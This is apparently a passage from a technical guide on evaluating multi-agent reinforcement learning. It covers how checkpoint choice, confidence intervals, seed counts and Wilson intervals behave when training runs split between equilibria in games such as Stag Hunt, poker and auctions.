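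The choice of checkpoint is central to a disagreement about solvers for general-sum poker. Sychrovský and colleagues changed two-player Leduc poker so that when players tie, each gets back only a fraction of their bet, drawn at random between 0 and 1/2 for each game. Both players can lose chips in the same hand, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

A game counted as solved if NashGap fell to 0.00001 or below within 262,144 steps. The meta-learned solver, which uses a neural network trained on such games, solved 96% of them, while predictive counterfactual regret minimisation, the same kind of solver without the network, solved 16%.

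Li and Huang object that these figures are trajectory minima, reported without the selection rule or the number of evaluations. The appendices to the 2025 version of the paper give some of this information. Sychrovský and colleagues scored the policies at only 19 checkpoints (steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), and for their Shapley games they state that they recorded the lowest score.

Li and Huang then ran their own test with a fixed selection rule:

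1. Run 16 solvers that need no meta-learning on each game, and save 128 checkpoints from each.
2. At each checkpoint, calculate an upper bound on NashGap from the regret totals and the value correction in their formula. Solvers that update the players in turn need an extra term, because one player's regrets refer to an opponent who has already changed.
3. Select the profile with the lowest bound out of all 2,048.
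4. Calculate its exact NashGap once.

They used three sets of 64 games. They chose the solvers using games from the first set, and fixed their plans for the other two sets before running the full group of solvers on them. The table shows how many games each selection rule solved.

| Rule for choosing the profile | First set | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest upper bound | 57 | 59 | 57 |
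| Lowest exact NashGap | 57 | 59 | 57 |
| Final average policies | 56 | 58 | 57 |
| Lowest regret total alone | 49 | 56 | 53 |
| Random solver and checkpoint, expected number | 22 | 22 | 23 |

For the final averages, Li and Huang still used the upper bound to choose among the 16 solvers. The result is almost the same as with a free choice of checkpoint, so choosing the right checkpoint contributed little here, and choosing the right solver mattered much more. The best single solver solved 80% of the first set, and five of the 16 solved none of it, which is the main reason random selection did so badly.

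The upper bound selected profiles as well as exact scores did, but keeping the records it needs adds about 28% to a run, while scoring all 128 checkpoints exactly adds only about 0.02%. The bound still helps explain where the remaining gain comes from, but it also requires going through every possible end of the game, so it does not help when the tree is too large to search.

### Open questions about the comparison

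The meta-learned solver's 96% is higher than Li and Huang's 89% to 92%, but the results come from different random games. Li and Huang give a 95% interval of 79% to 95% for their result on the first set. They also note that the number of games behind the 96% was not stated. If it was also 64, the seven-point difference between 96% and 89% is about one and a half standard errors.

The comparison is also between a single meta-learned solver and the best of 16 others. Running 16 solvers takes more computation on each game, while the meta-learned solver must be trained beforehand. A fair comparison would use the same games, checkpoints and total computation, and also report the meta-learned solver's final policies.

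The threshold affects the ranking too:

| NashGap threshold | Meta-learned solver | Li and Huang, first set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 98% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 96% | 97% |
| 0.00001 | 96% | 89% |

The meta-learned solver is ahead only at the strictest threshold, where a player could gain at most one hundred-thousandth of a chip per hand by changing strategy. In three-player Leduc poker, it is far behind. Its NashGap was 0.001, compared with about 0.0000012 for one of Li and Huang's solvers, where both figures are the lowest values each reached at any point in a run.

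The simpler solver's settings may explain some of the original gap between 16% and 96%. Li and Huang ran several versions of predictive regret matching, which the simpler solver is based on. The method solved none of the first set at the strictest threshold when every round was weighted equally, but 67% to 70% when later rounds were weighted more heavily.

Sychrovský and colleagues found that the meta-learned and ordinary solvers had similar average NashGaps across the biased Leduc games, even though they solved very different shares of them. One possible reason is that many runs reached a very low NashGap and then got worse. Another is that a few games with large gaps can dominate an average. For example, a solver that reaches 0.00001 in 96 games and 0.01 in the other four averages about 0.0004, the same as a solver that reaches 0.0004 in every game and solves none of them.

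## What a mean and confidence interval over seeds measure

Researchers usually train a method several times with different seeds and report the mean score with a 95% confidence interval. The interval shows how precisely these runs estimate the method's average score over many seeds, but not what a typical run looks like. In games with several equilibria, the average can be a payoff that no run produces.

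### Standard deviations, standard errors and intervals

Suppose n runs have final scores x₁, …, xₙ with mean x̄. The true mean is the average we would get from an unlimited number of seeds. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formulas for the first three measures below, and Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) recommend the fourth in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*.

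- The standard deviation, s = √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²/(n − 1)), measures how far single runs tend to be from the mean.
- The standard error, s/√n, estimates how far the mean of n runs tends to be from the true mean.
- The 95% confidence interval for the true mean is x̄ ± t·s/√n. The multiplier t is 4.303 for three runs, 2.262 for ten and 1.962 for a thousand.
- A tolerance interval is a range that should contain a chosen share of all possible runs, such as 90%, with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%.

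Here are all four for a method whose runs have a mean NashConv of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.03, assuming the scores are normally distributed.

| | 10 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Standard error | 0.0095 | 0.0009 |
| 95% confidence interval for the mean | 0.079 to 0.121 | 0.098 to 0.102 |
| Tolerance interval for 90% of runs | 0.015 to 0.185 | 0.049 to 0.151 |

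More runs shrink the confidence interval towards a single point. The tolerance interval stops shrinking once it matches the real variation between runs.

Tolerance intervals that assume nothing about the distribution need more data. To be 95% sure that the range from the lowest to the highest score contains the scores of at least 90% of all possible runs, a researcher needs 46 runs. With ten runs, the confidence is only 26%.

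### What the 95% refers to

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) explains that the 95% describes the procedure for calculating the interval. If we repeated the experiment many times with new seeds, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true mean.

A typical 95% confidence interval for the mean contains only about half of all runs when it is computed from ten normally distributed scores, and about 16% when it is computed from a hundred. Readers can easily mistake it for a range that contains 95% of runs.

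Some papers plot one standard error on either side of the mean instead. With ten runs, that band contains the true mean only about two times in three.

The interval also reflects only the variation among the runs. If every exploiter finds half of the true deviation gain, training more seeds will narrow the interval around half of the true mean.

### Rare failures

NashConv cannot be negative, so successful runs cluster just above zero, while failed runs can score far higher. Suppose nine runs end at 0.01 and one ends at 1.0. The mean is 0.109, the standard deviation is 0.313, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.115 to 0.333.

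The lower end of the interval is negative, which is impossible for a distance, and the mean is far from every run. The true mean also cannot be zero, although readers often assume it could be when the interval includes zero. A mean of zero would require practically every run to reach an exact equilibrium, and none of these ten did.

The interval is even more misleading when none of the runs fail. If one seed in ten fails, a set of ten runs will include no failures 35% of the time. All ten scores are then 0.01, and the interval is the single point 0.01, although the true mean is 0.109. Across repeated sets of ten runs, the nominal 95% interval contains the true mean only 65% of the time.

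Patterson and colleagues found such a case with DQN, which uses a neural network to learn the value of each action, on a small navigation task called PuddleWorld. About 5% of runs did very badly, so a sample of ten runs has about a 60% chance of including none of them. In the example they show, four of the intervals they tried missed the true mean. Another, which makes very few assumptions, contained it but was so wide that distinguishing DQN from another algorithm took as many as 1,000 runs, compared with 30 using the bootstrap.

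They report that about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals in this example, and 30 for an accurate mean. That seems optimistic as a general rule, because at a failure rate of 5%, 20 runs include no failure 36% of the time.

A narrow confidence interval from a few runs is weak evidence that a method is reliable. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports the final scores of 20 seeds per method in eight environments. On average across these environments, the interval extended about 90% of the mean to either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. But in two environments it was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to have similar scores.

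### Runs that reach different equilibria

Suppose ten runs of the Stag Hunt end at exact equilibria, five with both hunters hunting stag for a payoff of 4 and five with both hunting hare for a payoff of 3. The mean payoff is 3.5 and the 95% confidence interval is 3.12 to 3.88, which contains no run's payoff. With fifty runs of each kind, the interval narrows to 3.40 to 3.60, even further from the payoff of any run.

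NashConv is 0 in every run, so its mean is 0 and its confidence interval has zero width. A results table would then show a mean payoff of 3.5 and a mean NashConv of 0. No equilibrium of the Stag Hunt has both values, because its three equilibria give payoffs of 4, 3 and 3. Two hunters who each hunt stag 89% of the time earn 3.5 on average, but their NashConv is about 0.12.

The mean of 3.5 is the right figure for somebody who plans to train many new pairs of hunters and use all of them, since it is the average payoff they should expect per pair. If they plan to train only one pair and keep it, they need to know that the payoff will be either 4 or 3, and how likely each is.

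DQN shows the same pattern on Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Patterson and colleagues trained DQN 1,000 times. The mean return was about −425, but runs most often ended near −450, and some ended near −250.

### Medians, trimmed means, logarithms and the bootstrap

Researchers often replace the mean with a summary that is less sensitive to extreme runs. The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It rounds down the number dropped at each end, so with ten runs it drops the two lowest and two highest scores.

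| | NashConv: nine at 0.01, one at 1.0 | Payoff: eight at 4, two at 3 | Payoff: five at 4, five at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.109 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Median | 0.01 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.01 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Mean on a log scale, converted back | 0.016 | 3.78 | 3.46 |
| 95% bootstrap interval for the mean | 0.01 to 0.307 | 3.5 to 4 | 3.2 to 3.8 |

In the first two columns, the median and the interquartile mean describe the typical run well, but they don't show the failed run or the two runs that reached the worse equilibrium. In the third column, neither describes any run.

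The median is also unstable when runs split about evenly between the two equilibria. With nine runs, it is either 3 or 4, depending on which equilibrium most runs reached. If each equilibrium is equally likely, two such experiments on the same method will have different medians half the time.

Agarwal and colleagues introduced the interquartile mean to reinforcement learning for a different purpose, to summarise scores from many tasks. In a set of Atari games, a few very high scores can dominate the mean, while the median would not change even if nearly half the scores were zero. Dropping the extremes makes sense there because they mostly come from games that are very easy or nearly impossible.

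With a single game, the extreme scores are from runs of the method itself. Patterson and colleagues warn against dropping them. On a task with a cliff, some of their DQN agents learned to jump off it immediately in every episode, and an interquartile mean would leave those agents out. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) nevertheless uses an interquartile mean over nine seeds, dropping the two best and two worst, because returns in several of its settings were heavy-tailed or fell into two groups. If the smaller group has only one or two of the nine runs, the interquartile mean leaves that group out completely.

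A logarithmic scale suits scores that range over several orders of magnitude, and it keeps the interval above zero. In the first column, the interval becomes 0.006 to 0.045. But this interval is for the geometric mean, and the true arithmetic mean could easily be above it. The log scale also gives great weight to differences that do not matter. If the tenth run had reached 10⁻¹² instead of failing, the geometric mean would be 0.001, a tenth of what the other nine runs scored. The log scale also cannot include a score of exactly zero, because zero has no logarithm.

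The bootstrap, which here resamples whole runs, requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution and never gives a negative NashConv. But it can only reuse the observed runs, so if none of the ten failed, every resample is the same and the interval is again a single point. When one seed in ten fails on average, the bootstrap interval contains the true mean about 65% of the time, no more often than the ordinary interval. The bootstrap also doesn't help when runs split between equilibria, because it still estimates the mean.

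### How many seeds are enough

Several studies have tested how often nominal 95% intervals contain the true value on real training runs. All of them measured reward on single-agent tasks, so their results are only a rough guide for NashConv intervals.

In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) first ran the same program on a simulated running task with two sets of five seeds, and compared the results as if they came from two algorithms. A standard test found a significant difference (p = 0.031), and the bootstrap interval for the difference excluded zero.

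Colas and colleagues then drew pairs of small groups at random from 42 runs of one algorithm. The bootstrap found a false difference in about 10% of cases, instead of the intended 5%. The t-test did so less often, but its rate could also exceed 5%, perhaps because the scores seemed to form two clusters. They advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. They also point out that a standard deviation from five runs is about 6% too low on average even for normally distributed scores, and can easily be 40% too low.

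Larger studies found similar problems when they combined scores from several tasks:

- Agarwal and colleagues drew small samples from 200 runs of one algorithm on 26 Atari games. With three runs per game, the bootstrap intervals were too narrow.
- Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, repeated a whole comparison of four algorithms 1,000 times. The bootstrap intervals failed in 11.2% of the comparisons with 10 runs per algorithm and task, 8.4% with 100 and 5.7% with 1,000. They recommend between 1,000 and 10,000 runs.
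- Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 tasks and treated the results as the truth. Bootstrap intervals became reliable at somewhere between 10 and 100 seeds, depending on how they weighted the tasks, and they ask for at least 100. Highly cited papers often use one, three or five.

The recommendations differ so much partly because the studies address different questions. Colas and colleagues compare two algorithms on one task. In two studies, Jordan and colleagues rank several algorithms across many tasks and count a failure if any interval misses the true value.

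Precision also requires many runs, because halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calculates that detecting a gain of two percentage points takes about 99 seeds per method when the standard deviation is five points.

In a game with several equilibria, a researcher also needs enough seeds to find the ones that training reaches less often. The number of seeds needed depends only on how likely each seed is to reach those equilibria.

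| Chance that a seed reaches the equilibrium | Chance that 5 seeds miss it | Chance that 10 seeds miss it | Seeds needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 14 |
| 12.5% | 51% | 26% | 23 |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 299 |

The second row applies to the Stag Hunt, where gradient learning reaches the stag equilibrium from one random start in eight. In about half of all five-seed experiments, every run would reach the hare equilibrium, with identical payoffs and a NashConv of zero. A reader of those results would have no evidence that a better equilibrium exists.

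### Experiments in which runs split

Auctions provide the clearest evidence that changing only the seed can lead runs to different exact equilibria. *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2023) studies bidders in a repeated auction where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, with ties broken at random.

In one experiment, two bidders each valued the item at 4 and could bid 0, 1, 2 or 3. The game has two pure equilibria:

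- Both bid 2. Each wins half the time and makes a profit of 2, for an average of 1. Bidding 3 would win every time at a profit of 1, which is no better.
- Both bid 3. Each averages 0.5, and would get nothing by bidding less.

Deng and colleagues proved that a broad class of learning methods ends up playing one of these equilibria in almost every round. These methods rarely choose a bid whose average past reward is clearly below another's. Bidding 0 soon looks worse than bidding 1, and once both bidders have mostly stopped bidding 0, bidding 1 looks worse than bidding 2. The theorem does not determine whether the bidders stop at 2 or go on to 3.

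They then ran one such method 1,000 times, for 2,000 rounds each. The method usually chooses the bid with the best average so far and occasionally bids at random. In 868 runs the bidders settled on 2, where each earns 1, and in 132 they settled on 3, where each earns 0.5. The mean payoff at these equilibria is 0.934, with a 95% interval of about 0.92 to 0.94, although neither equilibrium has a payoff in that interval. A researcher who ran only five seeds would see just one of the two equilibria about half the time.

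The split depends on the method as well as the game. Deng and colleagues also tried multiplicative weights, which makes a bid exponentially more likely as its total past reward grows. All 1,000 runs settled on a bid of 3, the equilibrium with the lower payoff.

Neural networks trained with different seeds can also reach different outcomes, though it is harder to establish what they have reached. In Hidden Agenda, a game of crewmates and an impostor, ten seeds led to three different outcomes. Kopparapu and colleagues call these outcomes equilibria but state that they are basins of attraction of the learning process rather than Nash equilibria in the technical sense. A simpler agent, trained without extra information about the players' hidden roles, reached the same outcome in all ten runs, with the impostor winning by freezing the crew.

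### Testing for clusters

When payoffs are noisy, it may not be obvious whether runs form two clusters or just vary a lot. Hartigan's dip test is one way to check. It uses the curve that shows, for each score, the share of runs at or below that score. If the scores have a single peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the runs' curve and the closest curve of that shape. The p-value is the probability of a dip at least this large if the underlying distribution of scores has only one peak.

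Pant and Yu (2026) used the test in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, a collection of games in which players partly cooperate and partly compete. In a two-player game about a platform business, the returns of several related algorithms seemed to form a low cluster at around 3,000 and a high one above 40,000. With 16 runs per algorithm, the results were:

| Algorithm | Dip | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| MATD3 | 0.142 | 0.0036 |
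| MADDPG | 0.139 | 0.0050 |
| M3DDPG | 0.088 | 0.349 |

Pant and Yu therefore report two clusters for MATD3 and MADDPG but not for M3DDPG, even though all three looked similar on a plot. They say a paper should claim two clusters only if the test supports it, which is a sensible guard against seeing patterns in a few runs. But they also describe M3DDPG's returns as having a single peak, when the p-value of 0.349 means only that 16 runs were not enough to rule out a single peak.

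The evidence for the other two also has a weakness. Pant and Yu reached 16 runs by pooling different reward settings, in which players learned from their own payoff alone or also from their partner's. The clusters may therefore come partly from the settings instead of the seeds. Pant and Yu first noticed the pattern when they went from seven seeds to ten and returns fell by 59% to 93%. Adding three runs to seven can lower a mean of positive returns by at most 30%, so if these figures are means, the new seeds cannot fully explain the drop.

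The dip test also has little power to detect a small cluster. If eight of ten Stag Hunt runs earn 4 and two earn 3, the dip is 0.1, too small to rule out a single peak. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) trained an agent that operates websites. They concluded from ten runs of its hardest task that the results formed two clusters, with about a 30% chance of failure, and they argue that a mean and standard deviation are the wrong summary for such results. Their p-value was 0.07, so under Pant and Yu's rule they could not have claimed two clusters.

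Two clear clusters of payoffs do not necessarily correspond to two equilibria. One cluster may consist of runs that failed to converge, and those runs would have a NashConv well above zero.

### Reporting the share of runs

If a researcher can tell which outcome each run reached, the share of runs at each outcome is more informative than the mean payoff. A Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, gives the uncertainty in each share. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses one for the probability that a new seed will learn to reach a given stage of a task. When all 50 seeds learn to reach it, the interval is 92.9% to 100%.

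With ten seeds, the intervals are wide. If five of ten Stag Hunt runs reach the stag equilibrium, the 95% interval for the true share of runs that reach it is 24% to 76%. If all ten do, the interval is 72% to 100%, so up to 28% of seeds could still lead to the hare equilibrium. In the larger Stag Hunt experiment by Shcherbinin and colleagues, 27 of 100 seeds reached the cooperative equilibrium, which gives an interval of 19% to 36%.

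Sorting runs by payoff does not always separate them by equilibrium, because different equilibria can have the same payoffs, as in the lever game. In such cases, cross-play can distinguish the equilibria.

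## Comparing methods whose runs reach different equilibria

Suppose a researcher trains three methods on the Stag Hunt, with ten runs each.

- Method A always ends with both hunters hunting hare.
- Method B always ends with both hunters choosing stag with probability 0.9.
- Method C ends with both always hunting stag in five runs, and with both always hunting hare in the other five.

| | A | B | C |
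|---|---|---|---|
| Mean NashConv | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Mean payoff | 3 | 3.54 | 3.5 |
| Lowest payoff in any run | 3 | 3.54 | 3 |
| Highest payoff in any run | 3 | 3.54 | 4 |
| Mean payoff with a partner from another run | 3 | 3.54 | 2.39 |

NashConv ties A with C and puts B last. Mean payoff puts B first and A last.

### Which ranking to use

NashConv matters if the hunters can keep changing their policies after training. The policies from A and C should last, while further gradient learning would move B's hunters to the stag equilibrium and raise their payoffs to 4. B's worse score therefore correctly indicates that its policies may change, but the change would benefit both hunters.

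Mean payoff matters to someone who will use every pair they train. Someone who can keep the best of ten pairs should choose C, because one of its pairs earns 4. If hunters from separate runs must work together, C is the worst choice. There are 90 ways to pair a row player from one of its runs with a column player from another. In 20 of them both hunt stag, in 20 both hunt hare, and in the other 50 they fail to coordinate and earn 1.5 each on average.

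B's lead over C in mean payoff is also too small to trust. C's mean payoff is 3 plus the share of its runs that reach the stag equilibrium, so C beats B if that share is above 54%. If the true share is one half, C would come out ahead in 38% of repeats with ten new seeds. A 95% confidence interval around 50% would need about 600 runs to exclude 54%.

### Reporting runs by outcome

Means hide the fact that C has two kinds of run. A researcher can report the kinds separately:

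1. Before training, choose a rule that assigns every final profile to an outcome, with a category for profiles that fit none of the others.
2. Count the runs with each outcome and give each share with a Wilson interval.
3. Give the score and the payoffs within each group.

If k of n runs have an outcome and p = k/n, the 95% Wilson interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

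The 95% Wilson interval contains every value of the true share that a score test would not reject at the 5% level. For C, with 5 stag runs out of 10, the interval is 0.24 to 0.76. For A, with 0 out of 10, it is 0 to 0.28, whereas the simpler formula p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n) would give an interval of zero width.

The rule for classifying runs can decide the result. B's share of stag runs is 0% if a run counts as stag only when both hunters choose stag at least 95% of the time, but 100% if a run counts whenever further gradient learning would lead to the stag equilibrium. Both rules are reasonable, so a paper has to state which one it used.

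Some runs also change outcome late in training. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, a single-agent study with 50 seeds per method, one task was to trigger a lasting cure in a simulated patient. A neural network with a short memory triggered the cure in most test episodes for 68% of its seeds. But over the last 20 checkpoints, the success rate of 39 of the 50 seeds fell at least once from 90% or more to 20% or less. The study therefore classified each seed by a smoothed average over recent checkpoints and plotted every seed's final return as a separate dot.

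### How many runs separate two shares

The number of runs needed depends mostly on how far apart the shares are. This table gives roughly how many runs each method needs for an 80% chance of finding a difference at the 5% level, when the runs are independent.

| True shares | Runs per method |
|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 10 |
| 50% and 90% | 20 |
| 20% and 50% | 39 |
| 50% and 70% | 93 |
| 50% and 60% | 388 |

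Ten runs are enough only for very large differences. Halving the difference between the shares requires about four times as many runs.

### When the equilibria are unknown

In a large game, a researcher usually has no list of equilibria to match runs against, but can still sort the runs:

- Set aside runs with a high NashConv, which have not converged.
- Compare every player's payoff in the remaining runs, because two equilibria can have the same total and divide it differently.
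- Exchange policies between runs. If the mixed profiles keep the same payoffs and a low NashConv, the runs can share a group.
- Look for a simple difference in behaviour, such as how often the players cooperate.
- Train some runs for longer to check that they stay where they are.

The resulting groups are outcomes of training, and calling them equilibria requires evidence from the deviation gains. Training may also have rarer outcomes that no run reached.

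### Basin-entry probability

Shcherbinin and colleagues formalise the share of runs as a basin-entry probability. They first choose target equilibria by an outside criterion, such as payoff dominance. A method's basin-entry probability is the probability that its profile is in the certified attraction region of a target equilibrium after T training steps. This region is a ball around the equilibrium in which ordinary policy gradients always point towards the centre, so a known theorem guarantees convergence.

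In Skyrms's Stag Hunt, with the two stag probabilities as the parameters, the ball around the stag equilibrium has a radius of about 0.35. B's profile is a straight-line distance of 0.14 from the equilibrium, so all ten of its runs count as successes, compared with five for C and none for A. The ball covers about 10% of all starting points, which is less than the true basin, the 12.5% from which gradient learning reaches the stag equilibrium.

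The researchers used this idea to study Meta-MAPG, a method that adds two corrections to ordinary policy gradients. The own-learning correction accounts for how a player's current policy affects its own later updates, and the peer-learning correction accounts for how that policy affects the other player's later updates. In their version of the Stag Hunt, 27.0% of a grid of 441 starting points led to cooperation with ordinary policy gradients, compared with 42.6% with Meta-MAPG. The method gained 72 starting points and lost none.

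They then tested each correction separately, using 100 seeds in the Stag Hunt and in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. The table gives the share of cooperative runs with 95% Wilson intervals.

| Method | Stag Hunt | Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradients | 27% (19–36%) | 8% (4–15%) |
| Own-learning correction only | 27% (19–36%) | 8% (4–15%) |
| Peer-learning correction only | 42% (33–52%) | 32% (24–42%) |
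| Both corrections | 42% (33–52%) | 37% (28–47%) |

The improvement comes from the peer-learning correction rather than from larger updates. Ordinary policy gradients stayed at 27% in the Stag Hunt even when the researchers scaled their steps to match. A NashConv table might not have shown the improvement at all.

The results with neural networks were much weaker. The researchers trained five versions of a standard algorithm with 25 seeds each. In the cooking game Overcooked, two cooks on opposite sides of a counter must make soup together. The version with only the peer-learning correction had the highest mean return, 4.77, against 3.10 for the uncorrected algorithm. But one seed had a return of 117, and the other 24 averaged less than 0.1. The uncorrected algorithm learned to cooperate in four runs and the corrected one in only one, so ranking the two by their share of cooperative runs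 reverses the ranking by mean return. The Wilson intervals for these shares, 6% to 35% and 1% to 20%, overlap too much to support either ranking.

In a communication task, every version succeeded on 16 to 18 of the 25 seeds. The intervals again overlapped, and ranking the versions by share of successful seeds gave a different order from ranking them by mean return. In each of the other three tasks, either every seed passed the success threshold, every seed failed it, or all the players learned to defect. The researchers describe the evidence from neural networks as fragile. These experiments also classified runs by their return, because nobody knows where the basins are in such games.

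### Settings change the shares

The share of runs that reach an equilibrium also depends on a method's settings. In *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026) studied a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which players remember the previous round and sometimes act at random. For a range of settings, the game has two equilibria. In one, both players always defect except when they act at random. In the other, called Grim Trigger, they cooperate as long as both cooperated in the previous round.

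After each batch of play, a player moves its estimates of how good its actions are towards newly learned values. The learning rate determines how far they move but doesn't affect which equilibria exist. When the estimates move all the way, learning leads to Grim Trigger from a quarter of the starting points. Smaller steps can raise or lower this share, depending on the payoffs. In one setting, with 2,000 simulated runs for each learning rate, smaller steps raised it from a quarter to about 60%.

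A method can look better at reaching good equilibria just because researchers tried more learning rates for it. Suppose a method has 20 possible settings, and each reaches the better equilibrium in half of all runs. If researchers try each setting on ten seeds, the best-scoring setting will reach that equilibrium in about 79% of its ten runs on average. Patterson and colleagues recommend testing at least the same number of settings for every method and rerunning the chosen setting with new seeds. They also warn that researchers know their own method far better than the ones they compare it with, and suggest spending extra effort on the others.

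### Testing the difference

Checking whether confidence intervals overlap, as readers often do to compare methods, is too strict a test of whether the methods differ. If each mean's interval extends h to either side, the intervals separate only when the means differ by more than 2h. A test of the difference itself requires a gap of only about 1.4h, because the errors in two independent means are rarely both large and in opposite directions.

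Two results can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. In the Stag Hunt results for Meta-MAPG, the intervals for 27% and 42% overlap, but a standard test for two proportions gives p = 0.03. The intervals for methods A and C's shares of stag runs, 0% to 28% and 24% to 76%, also overlap slightly. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would divide five stag runs between two groups of ten at least this unevenly 3% of the time.

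Two methods may differ even when a test finds no significant difference between them. Colas and colleagues compared two variants of an algorithm on a simulated running task with five seeds each and found p = 0.1. They calculated that with so few seeds, the test had a 51% chance of missing a true difference as large as the one they observed. With ten seeds each, p was 0.0037.

### Pairing runs by seed

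Researchers can give two methods the same seeds and analyse the difference within each seed. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, sets out when this helps. If X and Y are the two methods' results for a seed, and n is the number of seeds, then the variance of the estimated difference is

[Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)] / n.

With separate seeds, the covariance term is zero, so pairing runs by seed helps if seeds that are good for one method tend to be good for the other. If the two methods have equal variance and their results have a correlation of ρ, pairing multiplies the standard error of the difference by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.9, this reduces the standard error as much as running ten times as many separate seeds would.

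Sharma tested this in a simulated economy in which a government and 100 households all learn, running it with and without a universal basic income on the same 22 seeds. Correlations between the paired results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. When the government aimed for both output and equality, the basic income reduced the Gini coefficient of wealth, which measures inequality from 0 to 1, by 0.039. The paired 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027. If we treat the same runs as independent, the interval is −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

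Sharma suggests that the correlations were high because the seed largely determined which of a few fiscal regimes, or basins of attraction, a run reached, with or without the basic income. Policies learned from the same seed were much closer to each other than policies from different seeds, which supports this explanation. If it is right, pairing should be especially useful in games with several equilibria, as long as both methods tend to reach the same equilibrium from the same seed. But the evidence comes from one simulator and one intervention, the basic income.

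Pairing does not improve precision if the seed has unrelated effects on the two methods, for example because their networks have different shapes and so start with unrelated weights. With few seeds, pairing can even widen the interval because it requires a larger multiplier. With five seeds and no correlation, the paired interval is about 20% wider than the unpaired one. If one method tends to succeed on the seeds where the other fails, the correlation is negative and pairing increases the standard error by up to 41%.

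*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language-model training, uses the exact McNemar test for yes-or-no outcomes. This test considers only the seeds on which one method succeeded and the other failed, and calculates the probability of a split at least that uneven if each method were equally likely to be the one that succeeded. In the Stag Hunt experiment with 100 shared seeds, Meta-MAPG had 15 more successes than ordinary policy gradients. The p-value is 0.00006 if Meta-MAPG alone succeeded on 15 seeds and policy gradients alone succeeded on none, but 0.017 if those counts were 25 and 10. The totals don't show which case occurred, so a paper that pairs its seeds should report both counts.

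Pairing runs by seed would not help in comparing A and C. A reaches the hare equilibrium with every seed, so its results cannot correlate with C's. The paired McNemar test gives p = 0.06, compared with 0.03 for the unpaired Fisher's test.

### Seeds and games

Many papers test a method on several games with several seeds each. The variation over seeds indicates how much the results would change if we trained the method again on the same games. To estimate how much they would change on new games of the same kind, we need the variation over games, because a method can be very consistent over seeds and still do badly on a new game.

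In the Stag Hunt, how often gradient learning reaches the stag equilibrium depends heavily on the payoffs. It does so from one in eight random starts when a hare is worth 3, but would do so from seven in eight if a hare were worth 1. Running a thousand seeds with either payoff would estimate that share precisely, but the estimate would be badly wrong for the other payoff.

Suppose a method's true average result varies between games with standard deviation σ_g, and between seeds within a game with standard deviation σ_s. With G randomly chosen games and S seeds per game, the variance of the overall mean is

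σ_g²/G + σ_s²/(GS).

More seeds reduce only the second term. If both standard deviations are 0.2, ten games with ten seeds each give a standard error of 0.066, and raising the number of seeds to 1,000 per game lowers it only to 0.063. Using 100 games with one seed each lowers it to 0.028 with the same total number of runs as ten games with ten seeds. But with only one seed per game, a researcher cannot tell whether different runs of the same game reach different equilibria.

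Treating all 100 runs on ten games as independent is a common mistake that would give 0.028 here instead of the correct 0.066. *Probe with Participation Trophies* similarly points out that asking one trained model 200 questions does not provide 200 training seeds.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the stratified bootstrap for Atari games. It resamples each game's runs separately and keeps the list of games fixed, so its intervals apply to new seeds on the same games. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that several widely cited improvements vanished or reversed once Agarwal and colleagues accounted for this uncertainty. To draw conclusions about new games, a researcher must also resample the games, which must be a fair sample of some larger family. Li and Huang's 64 randomly generated poker games meet this condition, but a handful of well-known benchmarks usually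 does not.

Precision can also vary widely between tasks with the same number of seeds. With ten seeds, the intervals in *CRAX* extended about 5% of the mean to either side on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest.

### A model report

A report on methods A, B and C could look like this:

> We trained each method ten times on Stag Hunt, with payoffs of 4 for hunting stag together, 0 for hunting it alone and 3 for hunting hare. Every method used seeds 1 to 10, and each had one setting and no tuning. All results are for the final policies. We counted a run as "stag" or "hare" if both hunters chose that action at least 95% of the time, and as "neither" otherwise. We set this rule before training. Our main comparison is the share of stag runs for A and C.

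| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag runs (95% Wilson interval) | 0 of 10 (0–28%) | 0 of 10 (0–28%) | 5 of 10 (24–76%) |
| Hare runs | 10 of 10 (72–100%) | 0 of 10 (0–28%) | 5 of 10 (24–76%) |
| Runs at neither | 0 of 10 (0–28%) | 10 of 10 (72–100%) | 0 of 10 (0–28%) |
| NashConv in each group | hare 0 | neither 0.12 | stag 0, hare 0 |
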